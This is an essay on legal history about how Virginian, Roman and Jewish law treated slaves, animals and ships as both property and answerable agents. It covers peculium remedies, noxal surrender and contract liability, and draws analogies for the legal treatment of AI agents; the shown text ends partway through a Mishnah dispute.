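# Owned but answerable: how law treated slaves, animals, objects and ships as both property and agents, and what this means for AI agents

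## How law separates persons from property, and who answers for harm

Several legal systems have let people own a being or a thing while also holding it answerable for what it did, or letting it do business for its owner. They did this with slaves in Rome and the American South, with oxen and dogs, with carts that had run someone over, and with ships. The same may now happen with AI agents, which are software that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as buying, selling or negotiating, without a person approving each step. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) reports that lawmakers and judges have classed AI systems as objects wherever they have ruled on their status. Lawyers normally trace the harm an object does back to some person.

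### Tom's case

In the summer of 1767 the justices of Orange County, Virginia, tried an enslaved man named Tom for breaking into a white planter's house and taking goods worth about five shillings. Tom belonged to John Baylor, a planter and county justice. There was no jury and no right of appeal. A plea called benefit of clergy spared many first offenders from execution, but Tom had already used it once. The justices sentenced him to death, and he was hanged. The historian Thomas Katheder tells the story in a book on the Baylor family, excerpted in Executed Today's *1767*.

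Tom could be hanged for stealing goods worth five shillings, but he could not legally own property himself. In *Property First, Humanity Second*, a study of Virginia's civil law, Higginbotham and Kopytoff trace the rule to an act of 1692. The act gave owners until the end of December to take over any horses, cattle and hogs that carried a slave's mark. After that, the churchwardens could seize the animals for the poor of the parish. An act of 1705 removed this grace period. Both acts covered only livestock, and by custom slaves kept some belongings, but in 1848 a Virginia court stated the general rule that slaves "can make no contracts, nor acquire any property".

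The law of theft required Tom to respect property rights, which he could never hold himself. The abolitionist William Goodell complained in 1853 that the slave became a person whenever someone wanted to punish him, but was a mere chattel (a piece of movable property) on all other occasions. Higginbotham and Jacobs (1992) open *The Law Only As an Enemy*, their study of Virginia's criminal law, with that complaint. Slaveholders knew about the double standard too. James Madison Sr. presided at Tom's trial, and his son, the future president, later wrote in the Federalist Papers that American law regarded slaves "in some respects, as persons, and in other respects as property". He was defending the constitutional bargain that counted three fifths of a state's slaves toward its seats in Congress.

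Enslaved people were persons, whatever their legal classification. Studying the rules that governed them does not defend those rules, and comparing those rules with the rules for oxen, ships or software does not liken the people to any of these. Court records also need careful interpretation. Schwarz (1988), in *The Shape of the Shackles*, drew on more than four thousand trials of slaves in Virginia and counted some 1,277 people convicted of stealing or other property crimes, but refused to treat the convictions as evidence that the enslaved were criminals. Court records also understate the violence against enslaved people because, as Higginbotham and Jacobs point out, most of it took place on plantations, where no judge was present.

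### Persons and things

Lawyers usually sort the world into persons and things. A legal person is anything the law allows to hold rights, owe duties or both, such as a human being or a company. Everything else is a thing, and persons can own things. Under this scheme, Tom's position looks like a mistake, because a thing should have no duty to leave a planter's goods alone.

The strict division between persons and things is more recent than lawyers often assume. Many credit it to Gaius, a Roman jurist who wrote a textbook, the *Institutes*, around AD 160 and arranged it under persons, things and actions (roughly, lawsuits). In *Animals, Slaves, and Corporations*, the legal philosopher Visa Kurki doubts that Gaius meant persons and things to exclude each other. The *Institutes* covers slaves under both persons and things, and Gaius nowhere denied that they were persons. His part on persons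 dealt with status, meaning whether someone was free or a slave, Roman or foreign, head of a household or under another's power.

The strict division between persons and things came from scholars who reorganised Roman law from the sixteenth century on. The French jurist Hugues Doneau turned *persona* into a technical term, and the German Hermann Vultejus seems to have been the first to conclude that slaves were not persons at all. Even then the division was not absolute, since Leibniz thought someone could bequeath a bridle to a horse. Kant made it stricter by giving persons a dignity and things only a price. John Austin brought the distinction into English legal theory in the nineteenth century, although he counted slaves as persons. If Kurki is right about this history, Roman lawyers who let a slave run a business were probably not breaking any rule of their own about what a thing could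 do.

Kurki recommends defining a thing as "something that people can own". Under this definition, something can be both a person and a thing, or neither. An outlaw, whom a court had stripped of legal protection, was neither a legal person nor property, so nobody owned him and nobody could steal him. A slave was property, so someone could steal him, but he was also a person for the purposes of criminal law. A business company is also both, since it owns its buildings and its shareholders own it, though some lawyers would say that they own only the shares.

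Calling someone property also leaves much undefined. The sociologist Orlando Patterson objected that the word means only that other people hold some unspecified rights over a person, and that husbands and wives hold such rights over each other. Higginbotham and Kopytoff reply that in Virginia the label itself had consequences. Once lawmakers had classed slaves as property, the rules that English and Virginian courts had developed over centuries for land and goods applied to them, with whatever changes suited the masters. A creditor could seize a slave for a debt, and a widow could claim a share of her husband's slaves, but no one could make such claims on a wife or an apprentice.

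### Personhood as a bundle

Lawyers state the usual definition of a legal person in several versions, and Tom's case shows that the versions conflict. He was a legal person when the justices tried him if one legal duty is enough, but not if the test is a general capacity to hold rights. In 2014 a New York appeals court required both rights and duties when it rejected a claim for a chimpanzee. By that test a newborn baby is not a legal person either, since babies bear no legal responsibility.

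*Legal Personhood* (Kurki, 2023) proposes treating personhood as many lawyers treat ownership, as a bundle of separate rights, duties and powers that lawmakers can grant or withhold individually. Some are passive, meaning the holder need not be able to do anything: protection of life, liberty and body, the capacity to own property, freedom from being owned, and standing to sue, through a representative if necessary. Others are active and require some understanding of what law is. These include the power to make contracts for oneself and responsibility for crimes and other wrongs. Kurki calls that responsibility "onerous" personhood, and the law can impose it without granting the rest, roughly as it did with Tom. A baby is in nearly the opposite position, with the passive rights but no such responsibility.

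| | Baby today | Enslaved adult in Virginia before the Civil War | Company today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can others own them? | No | Yes | Yes, through shares |
| Can they own property? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can they sue? | Yes, through a representative | Only to claim freedom | Yes |
| Can they make contracts? | Only through a representative | For the owner, but not for themselves | Yes, through its officers |
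| Do they answer for crimes? | No | Yes | In many legal systems |

Kurki admits that the bundle account draws no sharp line between persons and everything else, and that the older view is easier to explain. Another scholar, Raffael Fasel, has tried to save the simpler view by defining a legal person as a holder of fundamental rights, so that minor protections no longer count. This would make the line clearer, but Tom would not be a person, and his trial would be as puzzling as before. As a compromise, Kurki suggests calling anything with even one right or duty a legal "subject", and only the holder of a large bundle a "person".

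Much of this disagreement is about words. For slaves, animals and ships, it is more useful to ask which rights and duties a legal system gave them, and whether it imposed duties they had no means of meeting. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to AI agents, and suggests that a society could make them punishable without giving them a vote.

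### Contract, tort, crime, agency and vicarious liability

A contract is an agreement that courts will enforce. A tort is a wrong, such as carelessly injuring someone, for which the victim can sue for compensation. A crime is a wrong that the state prosecutes and punishes. One act can be both a tort and a crime. A free thief in Tom's place would have faced prosecution and also owed the planter the value of the goods, but Tom had nothing to pay with.

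In law, an agent is someone whose acts, within the authority they have been granted, bind another person, called the principal. A shop assistant who sells a coat commits the shop to the sale but has no claim to the money. An agent can have almost no rights of their own. A Virginia act of 1840 treated a fare paid to a slave running an illegal ferry as paid to the slave's owner. Higginbotham and Kopytoff suspect that owners had been avoiding prosecution by denying that the ferrymen worked for them.

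Vicarious liability makes a person who is not at fault answer for someone else's wrong because of the relationship between them. The standard example is an employer who must pay when a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist while working. Vicarious liability differs from agency, which makes a principal a party to the contracts an agent makes on the principal's behalf. Courts have often held principals to such contracts but refused to hold them liable for injuries their agents caused, particularly when the agent meant to do harm.

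### Five questions to ask of each case

A slave, an ox and a ship have little in common, but judges had to settle some of the same practical questions when one of them made a bargain or hurt someone. How Virginia settled them for slaves shows why each question matters.

1. **Whose contract is it?** Someone who sells goods to a slave needs to know whom to sue for the price. Virginia's judges enforced bargains that slaves made for their owners and refused to enforce those that slaves made for themselves. In 1828 a man named Sawney sued for his freedom, arguing that he had repaid his purchase price as he and his owner had agreed. The judges saw some evidence that the owner had received a wagon and three horses from him, and still held that they had no power to enforce such a contract. A lawyer in an 1858 case explained that a slave dealing with a master lacked the "agreeing mind" a contract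 requires. He got round the bargains that slaves made for their owners by treating them as acts of the owner.

2. **Who pays for harm, and up to what limit?** The cost can fall on the wrongdoer or the owner, or simply stay with the victim. Under Virginia's mill acts a miller who cheated a customer owed that customer fifteen shillings. If the miller was a slave, he received thirty lashes for a first offence and forty for a second, and his owner began to pay only at the third. The acts gave the earlier customers nothing from the owner. Where owners do pay, a rule of limited liability may cap what they can lose at a set fund or at the value of a thing. Roman law did this for many slaves' debts by means of the *peculium*, a fund that the master owned but let the slave manage.

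3. **Who bears the cost of punishment?** By hanging Tom, the county destroyed property of Baylor's. Virginia's legislators had dealt with that problem in 1723, in a statute reproduced as Encyclopedia Virginia's *An Act directing the trial of Slaves, committing capital crimes*. The judges who convicted a slave also set a money value on him, so that the colonial assembly could compensate the owner. In 1732 a court valued a man named Pompey at £30 and had him hanged the day after his conviction. Fines raised a different difficulty, which Chief Justice Roger Taney considered in 1859 in the case of Amy, a slave charged under a federal law against stealing mail. A slave could own nothing and so could not pay. Jailing her until her master paid would, Taney reasoned, amount to "punishing an innocent man for the crime of another".

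4. **Whose knowledge and intention count?** Many rules depend on what somebody knew or meant. Suppose a slave buys a horse for his master and notices that it is lame. If the master later complains to the seller, has he been deceived? Lawyers speak of imputed knowledge when they treat someone as knowing a fact because another being or system knew it. Virginia's legislators sometimes looked only at the owner's mind. Several statutes fined owners for their slaves' misdemeanours only if the owners had ordered the acts, agreed to them or known of them, which gave an owner some reason not to ask. With a cart the difficulty changes, because a cart has no knowledge to impute.

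5. **What happens on sale, hire or release?** A claim may follow the slave, animal or ship to a new owner, or stay with the old one. Hire splits control from ownership, so that two people can each point to the other. Release raises the question of what the freed person can claim for the time before. William Walker of Virginia, who died in 1789, had directed in his will that his slaves should go free once his debts were paid. His estate hired them out to raise the money, and they became free only in 1809. When the estate finally settled its debts in 1827, a surplus remained in the fund that their work had built up, and they asked for it. As Higginbotham and Kopytoff recount, a lower judge agreed, but the appeals court reversed the decision in 1833 on the ground that people held in slavery could not recover the profits of their labour. One of the appeal judges granted that the argument addressed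 itself "to our sense of justice", and ruled against them anyway.

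## Roman law: how a slave's contracts bound the master

In the 30s AD a grain dealer named Gaius Novius Eunus borrowed 10,000 sesterces in Puteoli, a port near Naples. The lender, Hesicus, was a slave acting for an absent master. A few days later Hesicus lent him another 3,000 and took a stock of Alexandrian wheat as security. Hesicus then took over the lease of the warehouse space where the wheat was stored. The other party to the lease, Diognetus, was also a slave. Tablets from the archive of a local finance firm record these deals (Pelloso 2018, *Serviles personae in Roman Law*).

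Hesicus's loans caused his master no legal difficulty, because anything a slave acquired, including the right to demand repayment, belonged to the master at once. The difficulty arose when a slave borrowed or bought. Richard Gamauf, a legal historian, explains the creditor's problem in a chapter of *The Position of Roman Slaves* (ed. Schermaier, 2023). The old civil law did not recognise an agreement with a slave as a contract, nobody could sue a slave, and a slave owned nothing to pay with. Virginia's judges later treated the master as the real buyer, but a Roman creditor could not, because the Romans had no general rule that let one person make a contract on another's behalf. A seller who had delivered goods to a slave therefore had no claim for the price. Masters suffered as well, since people were reluctant to give their slaves credit.

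Free children were in a similar position while their father lived. Even a consul, the Republic's highest magistrate, could own nothing until his father died or released him. A creditor could at least sue a son, but the son had nothing to pay with. The remedies that eventually solved the problem covered children as well as slaves.

### How the praetor made masters answer

The solution came from the praetor, the magistrate who ran Rome's civil courts and published an edict listing the claims he would allow. Between the third and first centuries BC, praetors introduced several remedies against masters. Gaius describes them in the fourth book of his *Institutes*, which Poste (1904) translated in *Gai Institutiones or Institutes of Roman Law*. Later jurists argued over the details, and in AD 533 the emperor Justinian published extracts from their writings as the Digest. Books 14 and 15 cover these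 remedies, and Scott (1932) translated both in *The Digest or Pandects*.

In each lawsuit the praetor gave the judge a written formula, which stated what the creditor had to prove and whom the judge should order to pay. For a slave's debt, the praetor named the slave in the first part and the master in the second. The judge asked whether the deal would have created a valid debt if the slave had been free, and if so, ordered the master to pay. Pelloso observes that this separated the person who owed the debt from the person who was liable for it.

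| Remedy | When a creditor could use it | Limit on what the master paid | What the creditor had to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Quod iussu* | The master had authorised the deal | The whole debt | The authorisation |
| *Exercitoria* | The master ran a ship and had put the slave in command | The whole debt | The appointment, and that the deal fell within it |
| *Institoria* | The master had put the slave in charge of a shop or other business | The whole debt | The appointment, and that the deal fell within it |
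| *Tributoria* | The slave traded with his fund and the master knew | The creditor's share of the trading stock and its proceeds | That the master knew, and deliberately shared out too little |
| *De peculio* | The slave had a fund, whether or not the master knew of the deal | The value of the fund, minus what the slave owed the master | A debt that would have bound a free person, and enough in the fund on the day of judgment |
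| *De in rem verso* | The slave had used the money or goods for the master | The amount used for the master | That the slave had used it in the master's affairs |

Gaius treated *de peculio* and *de in rem verso* as one action with two separate limits. Thefts and injuries committed by slaves fell under other rules, which let a master hand over the slave instead of paying (noxal surrender).

### Orders, ships and shops

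A master who told someone to deal with his slave had to pay the whole debt. Gaius thought this fair, because such a creditor relies on the master's credit more than on the slave's. Ulpian, a jurist of the early third century, accepted almost any form of authorisation, including a letter, the master's signature on the slave's contract or later approval. The authorisation could be as broad as "Transact what business you desire with my slave Stichus, at my risk". The master could withdraw it until the debt arose, and he was liable only for what he had authorised. If he had authorised a loan at six per cent, he was liable for that loan, but the lender had no claim on land that the slave had pledged without the master's consent.

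The action over ships, *exercitoria*, did not require an order for the particular deal, only that the master had put the slave in command. In Scott's translation of book 14, Ulpian explains that people can make enquiries about a shop manager before dealing with him, but a merchant in a harbour often has neither the time nor the opportunity to find out whether a captain is slave or free. The captain's status therefore made no difference, and neither did his age. Whoever ran the ship was liable even if the captain was someone else's slave. He was also liable for a deputy the captain had chosen and, in Ulpian's view, even for one he had expressly told the captain not to employ.

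Liability still depended on what the owner had appointed the captain to do. A captain told to carry vegetables or hemp did not bind the owner if he agreed to carry marble. Loans were harder to judge, since a captain could easily pocket the money. Africanus, a jurist of the second century, considered a captain named Stichus who had borrowed money, saying it was for repairs. The lender did not have to prove that Stichus had spent it on repairs, because that would have forced the lender to manage the owner's business. But the ship had to need repairs when he lent the money, and he could not recover the full sum if he had lent much more than the work required. Africanus also had doubts about a lender who advanced money for a sail on an island where nobody could obtain one.

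Under *institoria*, a master was liable in the same way for the contracts of a slave who ran a shop, a bank, a farm or almost any other business. Ulpian argued that people who profit from their managers' dealings should answer for their managers' contracts. If a baker let his slave take money in advance for daily bread and the slave failed to deliver the bread, the baker was liable. A master who had appointed a slave only to buy goods was not liable under this remedy if the slave sold some.

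A master could escape liability under the *institoria* by putting up a notice forbidding business with the slave. Ulpian said the notice had to be in plain letters, in front of the shop, readable from the ground, and in Greek or Latin depending on the place. If rain destroyed it, the master was liable again. He was liable even if the slave had taken it down to deceive a customer, unless the customer was part of the fraud. The notice gave only partial protection. Paul, a contemporary of Ulpian, held that creditors could still claim against the *peculium* of a slave named Januarius despite a sign forbidding all business with him.

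### The peculium and the master's gain

The *peculium*, the fund that the slave managed, was accounted for separately and could include land, goods, other slaves and money that outsiders owed. The master could take it back at any time. The jurists looked at what the master had actually set aside or allowed, and gave little weight to what he or the slave had written down. A master who recorded in his books that he owed his slave money did not owe it unless he had borrowed it or the debt had some other real basis.

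A creditor could sue on the *peculium* even if the master had never heard of the deal. The judge valued the fund on the day of judgment, so a claim could succeed although the fund had been empty when the suit began. The value was often hard to prove because the creditor had to establish the state of another household's accounts. Gaius remarked that nobody who could recover the whole debt by another remedy would be foolish enough to take this trouble.

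Before an outside creditor received anything from the fund, the master also deducted what the slave owed to him and to others under his control. In Scott's translation of book 15, Ulpian justifies this by presuming that the master was the most diligent creditor and had already proceeded against his slave. This was a fiction, since Gaius states elsewhere that no obligation can exist between a master and someone in his power. The master could deduct losses from the slave's thefts, but not the penalties an ordinary thief would have owed. If the master damaged or stole the slave's things, however, he did not have to credit the fund with the loss.

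Among outside creditors, the first to obtain judgment had priority, even if another had sued earlier. A creditor who recovered only part of the debt could sue again if the fund grew. If the master had dishonestly emptied the fund, the judge added back what the master had removed. Creditors could still sue the master for a year after he sold or freed the slave, and after a sale they could sue the buyer instead.

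An empty fund did not protect a master who had benefited from the deal. Gaius gives the example of a slave who borrows 10,000 sesterces from Titius, pays 5,000 to one of his master's creditors and spends the rest on something else. The master owes Titius the first 5,000 whatever the fund holds, and the other 5,000 only as far as the fund covers it. This remedy, *de in rem verso*, depended on how the slave had used the money, and the master's benefit did not have to last. Grain that a slave bought to feed the household counted even if it burned in the master's granary. Decorative stucco did not count unless the master had agreed to it, although the lender could remove it if he did not damage the house. If a slave borrowed money for the household and then spent it elsewhere, the lender had no claim under this remedy, because Ulpian expected lenders to check how the money was spent.

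Sellers could still lose heavily, as in a case from the writings of Alfenus, a jurist of the first century BC. A master had leased land to his slave and given him oxen to work it. They proved unsuitable, so the master told him to sell them and buy others with the proceeds. The slave sold them, bought new oxen without paying for them, and then ran into financial trouble. The master now had the new oxen, and the seller sued him. The seller could claim from the *peculium* only what remained after the master's deductions. He could also claim for the oxen, but only the amount by which their value exceeded the sale price of the old ones, because the master had already contributed that price.

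### A worked example

*Tributoria* applied when a slave traded with all or part of his *peculium* and the master knew about it. The master lost his right to deduct his own claims first and had to divide the trading stock and its proceeds between himself and the business creditors in proportion to their claims. He made the division himself, and a creditor could sue only if the master had deliberately given out too little.

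Suppose a slave's fund, or *peculium*, holds 10,000 sesterces. The slave owes his master 3,000 and owes two outsiders, A and B, 6,000 each. The master did not authorise the deals, know about them or gain from them, and he had not appointed the slave to manage a business. A and B can therefore claim only against the *peculium*. The master first deducts his 3,000, which leaves 7,000. If A obtains judgment first, A receives 6,000 and B the remaining 1,000.

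Now suppose the master did know, and the whole fund is trading stock. The three claims add up to 15,000 and the stock is worth 10,000, so each claimant recovers two thirds. A and B receive 4,000 each and the master keeps 2,000. If he had appointed the slave to run the business, he would have to pay A and B in full, which would use up the fund and cost him another 2,000.

| What the master did | Master's position | A receives | B receives |
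|---|---|---|---|
| Knew nothing (*de peculio*, A first to judgment) | Keeps 3,000 | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| Knew and did not object (*tributoria*) | Keeps 2,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Appointed the slave as manager (*institoria*) | Keeps nothing and pays 2,000 more | 6,000 | 6,000 |

Julian, a second-century jurist, worked through a similar calculation in gold coins. The stock was worth 30, the master had lent 15, and two other creditors had lent 30 between them. The master had kept his full 15. Julian said the master should have kept only 10 and still had to pay out the other 5.

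A creditor could claim on the *peculium* even when the master had known about the trade. In the example, A would do so if he expected to reach judgment before B. Gaius thought claiming on the *peculium* was usually better, because a slave might trade with only a small part of his fund. If only 5,000 of the 10,000 were trading stock, a division under *tributoria* would give A and B 2,000 each. A creditor who chose one action could not later use the other for the same debt.

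### Why a master might prefer not to know

In this example, a master who knew about the trading is 1,000 sesterces worse off than one who did not. Paul applied the same scale to a slave who ran a ship. The master was liable for everything if he had consented, had to share with the other creditors if he had merely known, and could deduct his own claims first if he had known nothing. A master who suspected that his slave was trading badly on credit had some reason not to look into it, as did the Virginian owners who escaped a fine if they had not known what their slaves were doing.

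The jurists made this harder by defining knowledge broadly. Ulpian held that a master lost his deduction if he knew of the business and did not object, whether or not he wanted it. Pomponius and Ulpian agreed that an agent's knowledge also counted against the principal, so a master could not keep his deduction by leaving his affairs to someone else. Still, much of the ignorance was probably genuine. Gamauf notes that the limit suited masters whose slaves worked far away, since they could profit from the business without supervising it or risking more than the fund.

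### Slaves who owned slaves, and debts that nobody owed

A tablet from London, dating from the late first century AD, records the sale of a girl named Fortunata, with a guarantee against defects. The buyer was Vegetus, a slave of Montanus, who was himself a slave of the emperor. Some slaves had a whole staff. When Musicus Scurranus, a slave of the emperor Tiberius who worked for the treasury in Gaul, died on a visit to Rome, sixteen of his own slaves, including a doctor, two cooks and three secretaries, put up a memorial to him. In law the emperor owned all these people, but an under-slave could be part of another slave's *peculium* and also have a *peculium* of his own.

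When a slave had slaves of his own, this could limit the master's liability a second time. Pelloso takes the case of a slave who has a ship in his *peculium* and puts one of his under-slaves in command. The master is liable for all the debts of the shipping business if he agreed to it, but otherwise only up to the value of the first slave's *peculium*. The law also treated each owner's knowledge separately. Pomponius considered an under-slave who traded with the knowledge of the slave above him but not of the master. The slave above him lost his priority over outside creditors, while the master kept his. The master could lose his claim because of what his free agents knew, but not because of what this slave knew.

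Under-slaves also complicated the accounts, because the same person could be an asset in one account and a debtor in another. In an example from Africanus, Stichus has an under-slave, Pamphilus, who is worth ten gold coins and owes the master five. If a creditor sued on Stichus's fund (*peculium*), Africanus counted Pamphilus at the full ten. The master could deduct Pamphilus's debt only from Pamphilus's own fund, and nobody can be part of his own fund.

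Strictly speaking, the debts in all these calculations did not exist. Ulpian wrote that "A slave cannot owe anything, nor can anything be due to a slave", and explained that lawyers who spoke of a slave's debts were describing a fact and not an obligation under civil law. The jurists called them natural debts. No one could sue the slave for them, but the master could deduct them from the fund, a free person could stand surety for them, and a slave who had paid one could not demand the money back.

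If a master freed a slave by will and left him the *peculium*, the slave's creditors needed somebody to sue. Ulpian thought they should not be able to sue the freed slave on the *peculium*. Another jurist, Caecilius, held the master's heir liable because the heir had possessed the fund and given it away. Pegasus advised heirs to demand security before handing it over. A freed slave who kept his *peculium* also could not sue the people who owed money to it until his former master had transferred those claims to him.

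### Was this an early form of limited liability?

Some modern scholars see the *peculium* as a forerunner of the business company, and the idea has returned in proposals for a "digital peculium" for AI agents. Barbara Abatino, Giuseppe Dari-Mattiacci and Enrico Perotti titled their 2011 article on Roman business *Early Elements of Corporate Form*. Gamauf calls the slave and his fund together "a limited liability trading vehicle". The master could lose no more than the value of the fund and anything he had gained from the deal, however many creditors there were and however badly the slave had managed. Ulpian even kept the creditors of different shops apart. If a slave ran one shop in the Bucinum, a district of Rome, and another across the Tiber, Ulpian did not want customers of one to recover their money from the stock of the other.

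The resemblance to a company is weaker when the business fails. Shareholders are paid only after the company's creditors, whereas a Roman master who knew nothing of the trade was paid first. In the worked example, he recovers all of his 3,000 while B loses 5,000. A master also lost his limited liability if he appointed his slave to run a shop, while shareholders can choose who runs their company and keep theirs. Roman limited liability therefore worked best for an owner who stayed out of the business, and it is a poor model for one who wants both control and a cap on losses.

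It is also unclear how often Romans relied on this limit. Pelloso accepts that it made slaves more useful in long-distance trade, but denies that this shows that Romans regularly organised their businesses through the *peculium*. He grants that the *peculium* may have been "a private fund rather than a way to structure liability". David Johnston, another historian of Roman law whom he cites, points out that a rule allowing limited liability does not show what people did in practice. The warehouse lease from Puteoli is consistent with these doubts. Pelloso thinks that Diognetus was probably trading with a *peculium*, but his master had backed the lease with an order and so was liable for all of it. One lease proves little, but creditors had good reason to ask for such an order, just as banks today often ask the owner of a small company for a personal guarantee.

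The *peculium* existed long before anyone could sue on it. Ulrike Roth has studied how farm slaves used such property within the household, where it gave them better access to food and clothing. Gamauf builds on her work and argues that the praetor created the action only after some of these holdings had become business capital. The jurists wrote mostly about the fund's value, because judges needed to know it. For the slave, the fund could be his family's savings, and a creditor's successful claim might use up all of it. Some slaves hoped to buy their freedom. Ulpian discussed one who had borrowed money and paid it to his master for his freedom. Ulpian allowed the lender to recover from the master only the amount by which the payment exceeded the slave's value.

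## Who paid when a slave did harm: Roman, Jewish and Islamic law

Unlike a merchant who chose to give credit to a Roman slave and could have asked for the master's authorisation first, a farmer whose barn a slave burned down had no choice in the matter. He also could not claim on the slave's fund, the *peculium*, because that remedy covered contracts and not wrongs. Roman, Jewish and Islamic lawyers all had to decide whether the owner should compensate the victim. Their answers differed, partly because they disagreed about how a slave's intelligence should affect the owner's liability.

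### Rome: pay, or hand over the slave

Under Roman law, if a slave stole, injured someone or damaged property, his owner could either pay the damages or hand the slave over to the victim, which lawyers call noxal surrender. The jurist Gaius thought it unjust for a master to lose more than the slave himself because of the slave's misdeed. Fathers once had the same option for their children, but the practice had died out by Justinian's time.

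This makes more sense as a remnant of revenge than as a way to compensate victims. In *The Slave as Man*, a chapter of his 1908 treatise on Roman slavery, W. W. Buckland accepts that the system began with private vengeance. At first, the victim could agree to take money instead. Later he had a right to the money, and the owner could hand over the slave instead of paying.

Suppose a slave named Eros, who would sell for 2,000 sesterces, steals silver worth 1,500 from Titius. Eros's master, Maevius, knew nothing about the theft.

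1. Titius sues Maevius, because Maevius has Eros in his power. An ordinary thief owed twice the value of the goods, so Titius claims 3,000. *Book IV* of Justinian's *Institutes*, a textbook of AD 533, applies the same penalty to slaves and free people.
2. If Maevius denies having Eros, Titius can make him swear to it. Alternatively, Titius can try to prove that Maevius has Eros or dishonestly got rid of him, and if he succeeds Maevius loses the option of surrender. A slave who had run away or was abroad did not count as being in his master's power.
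3. If Maevius admits having Eros, he must defend the case or give Eros up without a trial.
4. If he defends it and loses, he pays the 3,000 or makes Titius the owner of Eros. Since Eros is worth only 2,000, he will probably surrender him, and Titius is 1,000 short.
5. After a surrender, Titius cannot sue Maevius for anything else that Eros did to him. If Maevius pays instead, he remains liable for Eros's other thefts.

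An owner who knew nothing therefore lost either the damages or the value of the slave, whichever was smaller.

The claim followed the wrongdoer. If Maevius sells Eros before Titius sues, Titius must sue the buyer, even if the buyer knew nothing of the theft. If Maevius frees him, Titius sues Eros himself. If a free thief became a slave, his new master had to pay or surrender him. In this respect Roman lawyers took a slave's wrongs more seriously than his contracts, since a freed slave could be sued for a theft he had committed in slavery.

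Because the claim depended on who owned the slave, it could also disappear. It lapsed if the slave died before the case was properly under way. Julian held that an owner who abandoned a thieving slave escaped the claim, since the slave was no longer his. A slave who robbed his own master owed him nothing, even after being sold or freed, because no obligation could exist between them. The jurists disagreed about what happened when a victim bought the slave who had wronged him. Gaius's school thought the claim ended for good, while the rival school thought it could be brought again if he sold the slave. When several victims sued, the first to obtain judgment received the slave. The others presumably had to try suing that victim, as the new owner.

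### A burnt farmhouse, and what the master knew

Proculus, a jurist of the first century AD, discussed a case in which a tenant farmer's slaves burned down his rented farmhouse. He allowed the tenant to surrender the slaves instead of paying for the damage. If the house was worth 100,000 sesterces and two slaves worth 2,000 each had burned it, the landlord would lose 96,000. Ulpian, who reports the opinion, limits it to tenants who were not at fault. A tenant who had kept dangerous slaves was liable for all the damage, because he should not have kept them.

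Some victims received nothing. If an object fell from lodgings where a slave lived and hurt a passer-by, Ulpian found no suitable action against the master. The *peculium* did not cover such harm, and noxal surrender did not apply because the slave might not have done anything. Ulpian left it to the magistrate to punish the slave.

A master lost the option of surrendering the slave if he had known about the wrong and could have prevented it. Ulpian reasoned that a master who knowingly let his slave kill someone had committed the killing himself. Paul concluded that "knowledge" had to mean the ability to prevent the act, using the example of a master who watches from across a river while his slave injures someone against his wishes. This liability was personal to the master, so it continued after the slave's sale, release or death and ended when the master died.

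If the tenant in Proculus's case had watched his slaves light the fire and done nothing, he would have owed 100,000 instead of losing slaves worth 4,000. The rule punished masters who tolerated wrongdoing, but a master who stayed away from his slaves could still lose no more than they were worth. Similarly, a master who took no interest in his slave's trading had limited liability for it.

If two people owned a slave and only one had known about his offence, the other could surrender the slave to the victim. Paul thought it unjust that handing over a worthless slave should free the owner who had known, so he let the victim sue that owner for the rest of what was owed.

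Roman jurists disagreed about whether a master's orders excused a slave who did harm. Celsus, writing in the early second century, thought that the Twelve Tables, Rome's oldest code, expected slaves to refuse an order to steal. But he argued that the later *lex Aquilia*, a statute on damage to property, excused a slave who obeyed, because his master would have killed him for refusing. Julian disagreed, and Ulpian followed him in holding that the master's own liability was an extra burden on the master and did not excuse the slave.

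How often masters surrendered slaves in practice is unknown. Schermaier points out that Roman legal texts mostly discuss slaves who were involved in lawsuits, and reveal the general position of slaves only indirectly.

### Roman slaves as witnesses and suspects

Noxal surrender transferred a slave to a new owner like any other asset. But Roman rules on evidence and on the murder of masters depended on what slaves had seen and what they might do out of fear.

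Roman courts generally accepted a slave's testimony only under torture, because they assumed that a slave would otherwise say whatever suited his master. Ulpian called torture "fragile and dangerous", because some people could endure anything and others would say anything to stop it. Except in cases such as treason and adultery, courts could not torture slaves for evidence against their own master. The historian Tacitus describes how the emperor Tiberius avoided this rule in AD 16, at the trial of the senator Libo Drusus. Tiberius had Libo's slaves sold one by one to an agent of the treasury, so that they no longer belonged to Libo and interrogators could torture them for evidence against him.

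In AD 61 a slave murdered Pedanius Secundus, Rome's city prefect. Tacitus says that either Pedanius had agreed a price for the slave's freedom and then refused to free him, or the two men were rivals in love. An old custom, reinforced by a Senate decree in AD 10, required the execution of every slave living under the master's roof. Pedanius had four hundred in his house, including women and children. A crowd gathered to protect them, and the Senate debated whether to carry out the executions.

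The leading jurist Gaius Cassius Longinus, whom Gaius claims as an authority for his own school, argued for the executions. Cassius asked how the killer could have planned the murder, fetched a weapon and passed the watch without anyone noticing. He said that only fear could control slaves who came from so many nations. He admitted that innocent people would die, but compared this to the army's practice of killing every tenth man in a unit that had run away. The Senate agreed. Nero lined the route to the executions with soldiers, and all four hundred slaves were put to death.

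Ulpian later explained the policy by saying that no household would be safe unless slaves had to protect their masters at the risk of their own lives. The emperor Hadrian applied it to a maid who had been in the bedroom when someone murdered her mistress. She said the killer had threatened to kill her if she cried out. Hadrian ruled that she must die, since slaves should not put their own safety before their masters'. Later jurists did excuse slaves who could not have heard or helped, for instance because they were ill or locked up. A master who had failed to stop his slave's crime faced a similar test, but he risked only money. Executing Pedanius's slaves also cost his heirs a fortune, which the senators accepted in order to protect masters in general.

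### The angry slave and the neighbour's grain

The Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law that rabbis compiled around AD 200, includes a dispute about slaves between the Sadducees and the Pharisees, two groups that flourished before the Romans destroyed the Temple in AD 70. The Sadducees had close ties to the priesthood, and the rabbis regarded the Pharisees as their own forerunners. Posen Library's *Pharisees and Sadducees Debate Halakhah* prints the dispute among arguments about ritual purity, such as whether holy books make the hands unclean.

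The Sadducees complained that the Pharisees made an owner pay for damage by his ox or donkey, but not for damage by his slave. Brand, in *Disputes Between Pharisees and Sadducees*, identifies their argument as a *kal vaḥomer*, which reasons from a weaker case to a stronger one. An owner paid for damage by his ox even though he did not have to make it keep any religious commandments. The Sadducees argued that he should certainly pay when his slaves damaged a neighbour's property, because he was responsible for seeing that they kept some of the commandments.

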